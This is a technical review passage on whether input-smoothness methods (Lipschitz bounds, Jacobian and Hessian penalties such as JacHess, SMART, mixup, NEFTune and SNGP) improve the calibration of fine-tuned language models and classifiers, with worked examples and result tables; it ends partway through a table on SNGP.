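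Log loss alone imposes no such limit. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) proves that if training drives the log loss to zero, the network's Lipschitz constant grows without bound and its probabilities on the training examples approach 0 or 1. In the paper's simplest example, two training inputs, −1 and 1, have opposite labels. For a model with a logit gap of $Wx$, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-W})$, which is 0.313 at $W=1$, 0.0067 at $W=5$ and 0.00005 at $W=10$. The model classifies both inputs correctly at any positive $W$, but increasing $W$ always lowers the loss. Similarly, when the paper's authors trained a network on handwritten digits, the spectral norm of its weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while its accuracy on held-out digits stayed at about 99%.

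Capping the Lipschitz constant gives the loss a minimum that the model can reach. The cap therefore directly addresses one plausible cause of overconfidence after instruction tuning, which is that training keeps raising the model's confidence in training answers it already gets right.

In principle, capping a network's Lipschitz constant doesn't reduce its accuracy, because dividing all the logits by that constant gives a network with a constant of 1 and the same answers. Béthune and colleagues point out that the constraint limits the function's slope but not the shape of its decision boundary. They demonstrated this by training a network with a constant of 1 to 99.96% accuracy on images with random labels, which also shows that a slope limit doesn't stop a network from memorising its training data.

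### Less dependence on wording

Jukić argues that if a language model gives similar inputs similar internal representations, its confidence changes gradually and should differ less between two phrasings of the same prompt.

Suppose a model answers two phrasings of each question in a set. It gives the same answer both times, with 95% confidence for one phrasing and 55% for the other, and 75% of the answers are right. Its confidence is 20 points too high on one phrasing and 20 points too low on the other, so its ECE is 0.20. If it gave the same answers with 75% confidence for both phrasings, it would be calibrated.

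However, a model can be consistent and still miscalibrated. A model that gave 95% to both phrasings would be just as consistent, but its ECE would still be 0.20. The slope limit also applies to distance between embeddings, so it may not keep confidence similar across paraphrases that have few words in common. Jukić offers the link from smoothness to robustness and from robustness to calibration as a reason to run experiments, not as a theorem.

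### Uncertainty far from the training data

A more ambitious argument concerns inputs unlike anything in the training data. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, divide inputs into the domain the training data come from and everything else. The training data contain no information about the correct labels outside that domain, so no method can minimise the average loss there. Liu and colleagues instead minimise the worst-case loss, as if an opponent chose the labels of unfamiliar inputs to make the loss as large as possible.

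Suppose an unfamiliar input has four possible labels. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the opponent picks one of the unlikely labels, and the log loss is $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.30. If the model gives each label 0.25, the loss is 1.39 whichever label the opponent picks. Any other forecast gives at least one label less than 0.25, so its maximum loss is higher. The uniform forecast is therefore the minimax solution, the one with the smallest maximum loss. Liu and colleagues prove this for a broad family of proper losses that includes log loss and the Brier score.

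The best forecast over all inputs mixes what the model has learned with the uniform forecast over the $K$ labels:

$$p(y\mid x)=p_{\text{familiar}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{familiar})+\frac1K\,P(\text{unfamiliar})$$

For example, if a two-label classifier would normally give 96% confidence but the input has only a 50% chance of being familiar, the forecast should be 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 73%.

To make such a forecast, a model needs some measure of how far an input is from its training data, which Liu and colleagues call distance awareness. Ordinary classifiers lack it because their confidence depends on distance from the decision boundary, so an input far from the training data can still get high confidence if it is also far from the boundary. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for a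 common type of network built from piecewise linear units, confidence approaches 100% as the input moves further away in almost every direction.

Limiting the slope slows the rise in confidence but doesn't stop it. With a logit gap of $0.1x$, confidence is 73% at $x=10$ and 99.3% at $x=50$. The theorem assumes that inputs can be arbitrarily large and doesn't cover the attention layers of a transformer, so it doesn't apply directly to language models. It does show that a low Lipschitz constant is not enough to make a model uncertain on unfamiliar inputs.

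Liu and colleagues therefore add two conditions. The output layer must respond to distance, so they replace the usual one with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its training examples. The hidden layers, which compute a representation $h(x)$, must also roughly preserve distances between inputs:

$$L_1\,d(x_1,x_2)\;\le\;\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert\;\le\;L_2\,d(x_1,x_2)$$

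The upper limit is the Lipschitz condition. The lower limit prevents the network from giving very different inputs nearly the same representation. If a network trained on film reviews represents a tax form almost as it would a review, no output layer can detect that the form is unfamiliar. A Jacobian penalty enforces only the upper limit, and a strong one may push the network towards this collapse.

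The lower limit is easier to satisfy in transformers because each block adds its result to its input. If the added part has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\alpha<1$, then $n$ blocks multiply distances by a factor between $(1-\alpha)^n$ and $(1+\alpha)^n$. For 12 blocks, this range is 0.28 to 3.1 with $\alpha=0.1$, but 0.0002 to 130 with $\alpha=0.5$, which guarantees very little. Liu and colleagues use spectral normalisation to loosely limit $\alpha$. They consider strict distance preservation impossible in practice, because networks compress their inputs, and probably undesirable, because a very tight limit pushes each block towards copying its input.

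Rosca and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from earlier methods of this kind. Smooth features gave reliable uncertainty estimates when combined with output layers other than softmax, but a smooth output layer could not make up for features that changed abruptly.

The minimax forecast guards against the worst case and need not be calibrated. Suppose a classifier trained on film reviews is right on 80% of kettle reviews. The uniform forecast gives 50% confidence, which is 30 points too low. Keeping the 95% confidence the classifier gives to film reviews would be only 15 points too high. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their result assumes that labels are adversarial and that classes have clearly different meanings. They note that a non-uniform forecast is still sensible when a classifier trained to recognize trucks is shown a pickup truck.

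### When the truth is steeper than the model

Suppose that the true probability of a "yes" label is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(8x)$, and that a smoothness constraint limits the model to a logit slope of 2. At $x=0.5$ the true probability is 0.98, but a model that predicts $\mathrm{sigmoid}(2x)$ gives only 0.73. If the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, no model within the limit has a lower log loss than this one, so further training can't fix its underconfidence.

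The table compares this model with the true probabilities and with a model that is too steep:

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| sigmoid(32x) | 91.3% | 97.8% | 0.065 |
| sigmoid(8x), the truth | 91.3% | 91.3% | 0 |
| sigmoid(2x) | 91.3% | 71.7% | 0.197 |

All three models give the same answers and rank them in the same order, so they also have the same AUROC. Smoothing the steepest model would improve its calibration until the slope reached 8. Further smoothing would make it worse. At the extreme, a perfectly smooth model that always answered "yes" with 90% confidence would have an ECE of 0.4, because half of the labels are "no".

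The same pattern appears in real networks. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with different limits on the Lipschitz constant of the logits:

| Limit | Accuracy | ECE | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 0.230 | Underconfident |
| 4 | 78.2% | 0.135 | Underconfident |
| 16 | 85.5% | 0.032 | Underconfident |
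| 32 | 86.7% | 0.016 | Slightly overconfident |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.055 | Overconfident |
| None (standard network) | 93.0% | 0.047 | Overconfident |

The tightest limit gave an ECE almost five times that of the standard network. Accuracy also fell, although in theory a slope limit needn't reduce it. Béthune and colleagues attribute this kind of drop to the usual scale of the log loss, which suits unconstrained networks but not networks with small logits.

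The best limit on a network's Lipschitz constant is hard to predict. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a number $T$, which also divides the Lipschitz constant by $T$. In Chiron and colleagues' experiments, using the best temperature for a network trained with a limit of 1 to estimate the best limit gave about 1.85, but the best-calibrated networks had limits of around 32. Limiting the Lipschitz constant changes what the network learns as well as the scale of its logits, and the network with a limit of 1 was much less accurate.

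The right limit also depends on the amount of data. Chiron and colleagues adjusted the limit during training until the network needed no temperature correction. The limit settled at about 35 with 50,000 images and about 5 with 1,000.

Whether a Lipschitz constant is low or high depends on the scale of the input. If every input is multiplied by ten, a limit of 1 allows the same functions as a limit of 10 did before. On a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes, Rosca and colleagues found that a network with a limit of 1 fitted poorly, and that either raising the limit to 10 or rescaling the data gave a much better fit. A result at one Lipschitz constant may therefore not carry over to a model with differently scaled embeddings.

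### Stable confidence with falling accuracy

The argument has a different weakness under distribution shift, which is easiest to see with the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two data sets are. If each data set is pictured as a heap of earth spread over the space of inputs, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the earth must move to turn one heap into the other. For example, if every input shifts by 0.1 in the same direction, the distance is 0.1.

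An equivalent definition, which Rosca and colleagues give, uses functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The distance between data sets $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference that any such function can have between its two averages:

$$W_1(P,Q)=\sup_{\mathrm{Lip}(f)\le1}\;\mathbb{E}_P[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f(x)]$$

Now let $c(x)$ be a model's confidence, with a Lipschitz constant of $L$. Dividing $c$ by $L$ gives a function with a constant of at most 1, so

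$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_P[c(x)]-\mathbb{E}_Q[c(x)]\bigr|\le L\,W_1(P,Q)$$

If $L$ is 0.5 and the data sets are 0.1 apart, the model's mean confidence can change by at most 5 percentage points.

Accuracy has no such bound, because it depends on the correct labels as well as the inputs. For example, "unpredictable" is praise when it describes a thriller's plot but a complaint when it describes a car's steering. In the extreme case, the inputs stay the same and every correct label flips. The Wasserstein distance between the inputs is then zero and confidence doesn't change, but a two-label classifier that was always right becomes always wrong.

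ECE is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. For a model that is calibrated on the original data $P$, it follows that

$$\mathrm{ECE}_Q\;\ge\;(\mathrm{acc}_P-\mathrm{acc}_Q)-L\,W_1(P,Q)$$

If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% and mean confidence can change by only 5 points, the ECE on the new data is at least 0.25. Lowering $L$ raises this minimum. A steeper model could be just as overconfident, but its confidence could also fall along with its accuracy.

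The best reply is that smoothness may keep accuracy from falling. Let $m$ be the gap between the logit of the correct answer and the next highest logit, and let $L$ now be the Lipschitz constant of the logits. Chiron and colleagues use the standard result that no change to the input smaller than $m/(\sqrt2\,L)$ can make the answer wrong, provided the correct label stays the same. With $m=4$ and $L=2$, this safe distance is 1.41. If a shift consists of small disturbances that don't affect meaning, such as minor typos, a model with large safe distances will keep most of its accuracy, so its confidence should stay stable too if it is to remain calibrated.

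This works only if training reduces the slope by a larger factor than the gaps. Halving all the logits changes $m$ to 2 and $L$ to 1, so the safe distance is still 1.41. A smoothness method that mainly shrinks the logits can lower confidence but can't make the answers more robust. And if the inputs shift to a new subject where the same words imply different labels, a large safe distance doesn't protect accuracy.

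### The nearest positive theorem

The closest thing to a proof that regularisation produces calibration is a theorem that Fujisawa and Futami published in October 2025. It concerns L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of a model's weights, and not input smoothness. The model $f$ predicts a label of 0 or 1, and training minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr)^2+\lambda\lVert f\rVert^2$$

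where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and the norm $\lVert f\rVert$ is at most 1. If training stops at a value $\epsilon$ above the minimum, the smooth calibration error on the training data is at most $\sqrt{\lambda+\epsilon}$.

Suppose a gentle adjustment of the model's outputs could lower its squared error by more than $\lambda+\epsilon$. The adjustment can raise the penalty by at most $\lambda$, so the total would fall by more than $\epsilon$. That would put it below the minimum, which is impossible. So no gentle adjustment can lower the squared error by more than $\lambda+\epsilon$, and by the post-processing theorem, this bounds the smooth calibration error.

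In this bound, a stronger penalty makes the guarantee on the training data weaker. The penalty helps only on new data, by limiting overfitting. For one of the models that Fujisawa and Futami study, the bound on new data is

$$\mathrm{smCE}\le\sqrt{\lambda+\epsilon}+\frac{30}{\sqrt{n\lambda}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Even with a million training examples, perfect optimisation and the best choice of $\lambda$ (about 0.03), it guarantees only that the error is below about 0.35. The theorem is more useful for showing how the error depends on the penalty than for predicting its size.

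In their experiments on artificial data, calibration error was indeed lowest at an intermediate penalty when they trained with squared error. With log loss, an extreme penalty also brought calibration error close to zero, because the model predicted the base rate for every input.

The proof works only if the adjusted model belongs to the same class as the original. Fujisawa and Futami examine this assumption for kernel models, which base each prediction on weighted similarities to the training examples. They show that it holds for one measure of similarity, the Laplace kernel, when the input is a single number. It fails for the Laplace kernel with more than one input dimension, and for the widely used Gaussian kernel in any dimension. For those cases, they prove a weaker bound that tightens more slowly as the data grow. The single-number case is useful in recalibration, where the only input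 is another model's score.

None of these results cover transformers. Transformers have high-dimensional inputs and choose among thousands of tokens instead of two labels, and developers cannot tell how close training came to the lowest possible loss. The usual penalty on a transformer's weights also differs from the norm in the theorem, so the proof gives no limit on how much an adjustment would raise that penalty.

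A hard limit on input slope, the goal of many smoothness methods, violates the proof's main assumption. For example, if the model predicts $\mathrm{sigmoid}(2x)$ and the true probability is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(8x)$, a simple adjustment towards the true function would lower the loss, but the result would be steeper than the limit allows.

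## Do penalties on input sensitivity improve calibration in fine-tuning?

Penalties on input sensitivity have lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in some fine-tuned language models, but those models also became more accurate, which may explain the improvement. *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models* (Jukić and Šnajder, 2025) provides the main evidence. It introduced JacHess, a method that lowered the ECE of all five models tested. In another group's experiments, a similar but older penalty barely changed accuracy or average ECE.

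### How JacHess works

JacHess penalises a model when its internal representations change sharply with its input. It penalises both the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how fast the slope changes. The Jacobian penalty pushes a function towards being flat, while the Hessian penalty allows a constant slope and only discourages curvature.

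JacHess treats the token embeddings as the input, each block of the transformer as a layer and the block's representation as an output. For a network with $K$ layers, the penalty is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\Bigl(\lVert J_k\rVert_F+\sum_{d\in D_k}\lVert H_{k,d}\rVert_F\Bigr)$$

Here $J_k$ is the Jacobian of layer $k$, $H_{k,d}$ is the Hessian of its output dimension $d$, $D_k$ is a random sample of those dimensions, and $\lambda_k$ is the layer's weight. The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is never smaller than the spectral norm, so a low Frobenius norm guarantees a low local slope. But the penalty applies only at the inputs used to compute it, so it doesn't bound the Lipschitz constant elsewhere.

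Computing these matrices in full would take far too long, so JacHess estimates their norms with random projections. If the entries of a vector $v$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v^{\top}J\rVert^2=\lVert J\rVert_F^2$$

For example, let $J$ have 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its squared norm is 10. Then $v^{\top}J$ is $(3v_1, v_2)$, and its squared length is $9v_1^2+v_2^2$. Each squared entry of $v$ averages 1, so the squared length averages 10. One projection needs only the derivative of a single number, $v^{\top}f(x)$, rather than a separate derivative for each output.

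The Hessians take more computation because every output dimension has its own, and each of BERT's layers has 768 dimensions per token. JacHess therefore samples a few dimensions. Llama 2's average score on the GLUE tasks was 0.873 with no Hessians, 0.895 with ten dimensions per layer and 0.880 with fifty. Jukić and Šnajder attribute the drop at fifty to excessive smoothing.

The layer weights depend on how smooth each layer was before fine-tuning. An earlier preprint by Jukić and Šnajder gives the formula as $\lambda=\xi\,\mathrm{softmax}(-j)$, where $j$ lists the layers' Jacobian norms and $\xi$ is a constant equal to the learning rate. If three layers have norms of 1, 2 and 3, they receive 67%, 24% and 9% of the total weight. The smoothest layer gets the strongest penalty, which is meant to preserve the pattern of smoothness from pretraining. When the roughest layers were penalised most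 instead, Llama 2's average score was 0.819, compared with 0.868 with no penalty.

The main version of JacHess alternates between ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples and minimising the penalty alone on 1,000 unlabelled examples from the same task. The penalty is lowest when the model's representations don't change with the input at all, so the labelled step is needed to keep them informative. With 10,000 labelled examples, the extra step makes training take about 1.22 times as long.

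### The calibration results

Jukić and Šnajder fine-tuned BERT, Llama 2 7B and three sizes of OPT, an older model family from Meta. They limited each of the larger tasks to 10,000 labelled examples and repeated every run with five random seeds. For Llama 2 and the largest OPT model they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They measured calibration on the six GLUE tasks with two labels, using softmax probabilities and eight bins.

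They compared JacHess with Cross-Hölder regularisation, which penalises the Jacobian and Hessian of the final logits but not those of the intermediate layers. Both penalties used the unlabelled examples. The table gives averages over the six tasks:

| Model | ECE, no penalty | ECE, Cross-Hölder | ECE, JacHess | Brier, no penalty | Brier, Cross-Hölder | Brier, JacHess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
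| BERT | 0.042 | 0.039 | 0.035 | 0.213 | 0.202 | 0.184 |
| OPT 125M | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.256 | 0.233 | 0.204 |
| OPT 1.3B | 0.038 | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.184 | 0.193 | 0.157 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.189 | 0.157 | 0.094 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.167 | 0.163 | 0.089 |

JacHess lowered ECE in every model, by 17% in BERT and by half in Llama 2. Cross-Hölder had smaller effects and raised the ECE of OPT 1.3B. All the models were fairly well calibrated to begin with, so the largest improvement was only 1.7 percentage points.

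Cross-Hölder may have helped calibration less than JacHess because it made the models less smooth than intended. When Jukić and Šnajder added random noise to the embeddings, models trained with JacHess were noticeably more robust than models trained without a penalty, but models trained with Cross-Hölder were not. This fits the idea that smoothness helps calibration, but JacHess also raised accuracy more than Cross-Hölder did.

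### How much of the improvement is due to accuracy?

Higher accuracy by itself lowers an overconfident model's ECE by about as much as accuracy rises. Jukić and Šnajder report plain accuracy for three of the six tasks. The table compares the average rise on those three with the fall in ECE over all six, both in percentage points:

| Model | Rise in accuracy with JacHess | Fall in ECE with JacHess |
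|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| OPT 125M | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| OPT 1.3B | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| OPT 6.7B | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.1 | 1.7 |

In every model, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell, so better answers could account for the whole drop in ECE, with no reduction in confidence. This explanation is unproven because the other three tasks use different measures of performance and the models may not have been overconfident on every task. But the theoretical argument for smoothness was that it would restrain confidence, and these results could have occurred even if it didn't.

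Cross-Hölder raised OPT 1.3B's accuracy on the same three tasks by 1.0 point but raised its ECE by 0.4 points, so accuracy can also improve while calibration worsens. If the model was overconfident, the penalty must have made it even more confident.

The Brier scores fell by much more than ECE did, but most of that fall probably came from better discrimination and accuracy rather than better calibration. Llama 2's score, for example, dropped by 0.078. The miscalibration part of a Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Gaps are at most 1, so squaring can't make them larger, and an ECE of 0.034 limits this part to about 0.034, or 0.068 if the score adds up the squared errors for both labels. Miscalibration would reach these limits only if a few answers had gaps of 100 percentage points. If the gap were 3.4 points on every answer, miscalibration would contribute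 only 0.001 or 0.002, a small fraction of the drop.

The Brier scores are also hard to reconcile with the accuracies. Jukić defines the score using one probability per example. Without the penalty, Llama 2 averages 88.8% accuracy on the three tasks. A model with that accuracy and Llama 2's ECE could score at most about 0.13 on this scale, but the reported score is 0.167. Counting both labels would double the scale and make 0.167 possible. But on the doubled scale, a calibrated two-label model can't score below its error rate, and OPT 6.7B with JacHess scores 0.094, below its average error rate of 11.2% on the three tasks. The other tasks may explain the discrepancy, but the exact Brier scores deserve some caution.

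### What the JacHess experiments leave open

Jukić and Šnajder test the GLUE scores for statistical significance but give no margins of error for the calibration results. Some of the test sets are small enough for chance to matter. RTE, one of the six, has only 277 examples in its development set. On those examples, a perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly over the four bins between 50% and 100% would still have a measured ECE of about 0.04 on average. Averaging over tasks and seeds reduces this noise, and an improvement in all five models is unlikely to be pure luck, but the size of each improvement is uncertain.

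The calibration comparison also omits temperature scaling, which needs no retraining and can't change a model's answers. Without it, readers can't tell whether JacHess improves calibration more than temperature scaling does, or whether JacHess would still help after temperature scaling.

Several methods appear in the accuracy results but not the calibration results, including L2 regularisation, sharpness-aware minimisation and task-adaptive pretraining, which continues language-model training on unlabelled text from the task. Task-adaptive pretraining raised Llama 2's average GLUE score from 0.868 to 0.875, compared with 0.895 for JacHess. If higher accuracy causes the fall in ECE, task-adaptive pretraining might lower ECE too. The calibration results also omit the version of JacHess that uses only the training examples, so they don't show how much of the calibration gain depends on the extra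 unlabelled data.

Jukić and Šnajder did test the models on damaged and unfamiliar text, but they measured only performance, so it is unknown whether the models' confidence stayed in line with their accuracy. When they replaced 20% of the tokens with a marker for unknown words, Llama 2's average score was 0.829 with JacHess and 0.786 without it. They also trained models on one dataset and tested them on another with the same task. JacHess raised Llama 2's score on all six pairs of datasets, by 1.4 to 7.1 points. The largest gain was for a model trained to recognise paraphrases in pairs of Quora questions and tested on pairs of sentences from another dataset.

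Jukić's thesis contains the same calibration figures, and no one seems to have replicated them independently or tested JacHess on an instruction-tuned model. The evidence so far comes from classifiers with a new output layer, built on models from 2023 or earlier.

### Penalising the effect of small perturbations

Another way to promote input smoothness is to move the embeddings slightly and penalise any change in the model's predictions. This needs no estimates of the Jacobian or Hessian. Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, add the following penalty to the usual loss when they fine-tune a language model:

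$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\lVert\tilde x_i-x_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(\tilde x_i)\,\|\,f(x_i)\bigr)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(x_i)\,\|\,f(\tilde x_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $x_i$ is the original embedding, $\tilde x_i$ is a nearby point, and $f$ gives the model's probabilities. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. For example, if a small move changes the probabilities of two classes from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, the term in brackets is 0.081. The maximum is the largest value of this term for any move within a distance of $\epsilon$. In practice, SMART starts from a slightly perturbed embedding and takes one step in the direction that increases the difference most.

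SMART was designed to improve accuracy on small datasets. On RTE, it raised BERT's accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2%. On MNLI, a much larger inference dataset, it raised accuracy only from 84.5% to 85.6%. The smoothness penalty may not explain all of these gains, because SMART also discourages each update from changing the model's predictions too much.

The penalty itself comes from an earlier method called virtual adversarial training. Kong, Jiang and colleagues (2020) measured its effect on calibration in *Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data*. They fine-tuned BERT to sort newsgroup posts, scientific articles and questions from Yahoo into topics. Each collection came in a full version and a version without some of its topics, which makes six datasets. They chose each method's settings to give the lowest ECE on held-out data, so the penalty had a fair chance.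 These are averages over the six datasets:

| Method | Average ECE | Datasets with lower ECE than plain fine-tuning | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.092 | n/a | 79.8% |
| Virtual adversarial training | 0.089 | 3 of 6 | 80.0% |
| Mixup | 0.056 | 6 of 6 | 79.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.050 | 6 of 6 | 79.8% |
| Label smoothing | 0.047 | 6 of 6 | 79.9% |
| Kong and colleagues' method | 0.035 | 6 of 6 | 79.8% |

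Virtual adversarial training had almost no effect on average ECE. ECE fell from 0.105 to 0.079 on the full Yahoo dataset but rose from 0.101 to 0.110 on the reduced one. This is the most useful comparison for separating smoothness from accuracy, because accuracy barely changed and the plain model had plenty of room for improvement. It suggests that encouraging stable predictions near the training examples isn't enough to correct overconfidence, since a model can be equally overconfident before and after its input is perturbed.

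The result may not apply to JacHess, which also smooths the intermediate layers and penalises curvature. Comparing the methods directly would require testing both on the same tasks. Jukić and Šnajder also describe R3F, a related method that perturbs the embeddings with random noise instead of searching for the worst-case perturbation, but they don't test it.

### Mixing training examples

Mixup promotes smoothness between training examples as well as around them. It combines two examples and their labels in the same proportions:

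$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

With $\lambda=0.7$, mixing a positive and a negative film review produces an input 70% of the way from the negative review's embeddings to the positive review's, with a target of 70% positive and 30% negative. This teaches the model to change its prediction gradually between the two reviews. It also replaces hard labels with soft ones, so any improvement in calibration could come from the soft labels rather than from the smoother change in predictions.

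Mixup lowered ECE on all six of Kong and colleagues' datasets. Park and Caragea (2022), in *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup*, found the opposite for BERT on three other tasks. SNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, QQP whether two questions mean the same, and SWAG which of four continuations is most plausible. The figures are ECEs:

| Method | SNLI | QQP | SWAG |
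|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.025 | 0.027 | 0.025 |
| Mixup | 0.077 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| Park and Caragea's guided mixup | 0.013 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| Plain fine-tuning with temperature scaling | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Guided mixup with temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

A natural explanation is that mixup lowers confidence, which helps an overconfident model but makes a well-calibrated one underconfident. Kong and colleagues' plain models had much higher ECEs than Park and Caragea's, perhaps because they were trained for up to ten passes through small datasets, while Park and Caragea's were trained for at most three.

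However, Park and Caragea's results on unfamiliar data don't fit this explanation well. The model trained with mixup on SNLI had an accuracy of 69.2% and an ECE of 0.195 on MNLI, which has more varied text. If this calibration error were all underconfidence, the model's average confidence on MNLI would be about 50%, even though it must have been at least 81% on SNLI. More plausibly, the model was overconfident, with an average confidence of about 89%. It is therefore unclear why the two papers disagree.

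Park and Caragea took the results for plain fine-tuning from an earlier paper and ran the mixup experiments themselves. They used the same training settings and data splits, but other differences between the two sets of runs could explain part of the gap in ECE.

Their guided version chooses which examples to mix. It splits the training set into easier and harder halves based on the gap between the correct label's logit and the highest other logit, averaged over training. It then combines each example with two from the other half, one that affects the loss in a similar way and one that affects it very differently. This avoided the damage from ordinary mixup and kept accuracy close to that of plain fine-tuning. On familiar data, though, plain fine-tuning followed by temperature scaling had a lower ECE than guided mixup alone on all three tasks. When temperature scaling was applied to both,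 their ECEs were about equal.

### Smoother inputs or softer labels?

The method Kong and colleagues proposed had the lowest average ECE in their experiments. They describe one of its two parts as a smoothness constraint. This part moves an example's embedding by at most 0.0001 in each coordinate, in the direction that makes its features more like those of another example. It then trains the model on the moved embedding, with a label that combines 90% of the original label and 10% of the other example's.

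The input barely moves, but the label changes noticeably whenever the two examples belong to different classes. The method may therefore work mostly by softening the labels. Kong and colleagues' tests of this part alone support that explanation. On the reduced newsgroup dataset, ECE was 0.092 with plain fine-tuning and 0.028 with the best movement limit they tried, 0.01. With a limit a thousand times smaller, ECE was 0.047, so about 70% of the improvement remained. The proportion was similar on the full dataset. The full method's ECE was also stable over a wide range of movement limits, but it began to rise when the other example's share of the label exceeded 20%.

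The method's other part works against smoothness. It moves a training example's embedding by 0.001 in the direction that increases the loss, then trains the model to be as uncertain as possible at the new point. With 15 topics, the target is a probability of about 7% for each. Because the model should still be confident at the original example, its predictions have to change steeply over a very short distance. Used alone, this part lowered ECE on the reduced newsgroup dataset from 0.092 to 0.065, but accuracy fell by about one point. When Kong and colleagues made the distance too small, the model became underconfident and ECE rose sharply.

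### Noisy embeddings in instruction tuning

The chatbot training method most similar to these is NEFTune, which adds random noise to the embeddings during instruction tuning. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used it to train Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses. The model's score on AlpacaEval, an automatic comparison of chatbot responses, rose from 29.8% to 64.7%. The method also helped a version of Llama 2 already trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

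AlpacaEval measures the quality of responses, so this result doesn't show whether NEFTune affects calibration. Noise alone may not prevent overconfidence. It makes the training examples harder to fit exactly, which may slow the rise in confidence, but the loss is still lowest when the model assigns all its probability to the one training response for every noisy version of the prompt.

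## Does bounding the Lipschitz constant of the network improve calibration?

Bounding a network's Lipschitz constant has not reliably improved calibration on its own. SNGP, the best-known method that uses such a constraint, lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on text, images and DNA sequences, but on images nearly all of the improvement came from its other component, a new output layer. Its text experiment constrained only one layer of BERT. Researchers have since trained small language models with a bound on the whole network, but they measured accuracy and loss rather than calibration. For the larger of these models, the bound was either so tight that accuracy almost halved or so loose that it did not limit the model's confidence.

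### How spectral normalisation works

Penalties such as JacHess discourage steep slopes at the inputs used in training. A Lipschitz bound limits the slope at every input, including ones unlike the training data. The usual way to get such a bound is to limit the largest singular value of each layer's weight matrix $W$.

Spectral normalisation estimates this value, $\hat\lambda$, at every training step. If it exceeds a chosen limit $c$, the method rescales the whole matrix:

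$$W\leftarrow\frac{c}{\hat\lambda}\,W$$

Suppose a matrix has singular values of 3 and 1 and the limit is 0.95. The method multiplies every weight by 0.317, and the singular values become 0.95 and 0.32. The second shrinks too, even though only the first exceeded the limit. A matrix already within the limit doesn't change.

The estimate comes from power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most. Liu and colleagues, who developed SNGP, found that one round per training step was enough.

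SNGP relies on this constraint to limit both how much the hidden layers can stretch distances and how much they can shrink them (the bi-Lipschitz condition). The limit on shrinking holds only if the part that each block adds to its input has a Lipschitz constant below 1. With a constant of 6, the added part could cancel the input completely.

Distance between embeddings is only a rough guide to difference in meaning. Liu and colleagues prove that a two-sided bound on how much the network changes embedding distances also bounds how much it changes distances in meaning, but more loosely. For example, if the network shrinks embedding distances by at most a factor of two, and two sentences are ten times further apart in meaning than in their embeddings, the bound guarantees only that the network shrinks their distance in meaning by at most a factor of 20.

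### What the Gaussian-process layer adds

SNGP stands for spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process. Its second component replaces the usual output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which gives a variance as well as a logit. The layer passes the network's final representation through 1,024 or 2,048 fixed random cosine functions, and training fits only the weights that combine them into logits. A final pass through the training data then records which regions of the representation space the examples cover. The variance $v$ is low near those examples and high far from them, and it reduces the model's confidence:

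$$p=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\text{logits}}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}v}}\right)$$

With two labels and a logit gap of 4, the confidence falls from 98% at a variance of 0 to 86% at a variance of 10 and 65% at a variance of 100.

This is similar to temperature scaling, except that the divisor depends on the input. Liu and colleagues tune the overall size of the variance on held-out data and point out that it acts much like a temperature. The plain networks in their main comparisons have no such correction, so temperature scaling might give them some of the Gaussian-process layer's advantage on familiar data.

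### One component at a time

Because SNGP makes two changes, Liu and colleagues also tested each one alone. The table gives the ECE of each version, averaged over ten training runs:

| Test data | Plain | Spectral normalisation only | Gaussian process only | Both (SNGP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC requests, in scope and out of scope | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.075 | 0.014 |
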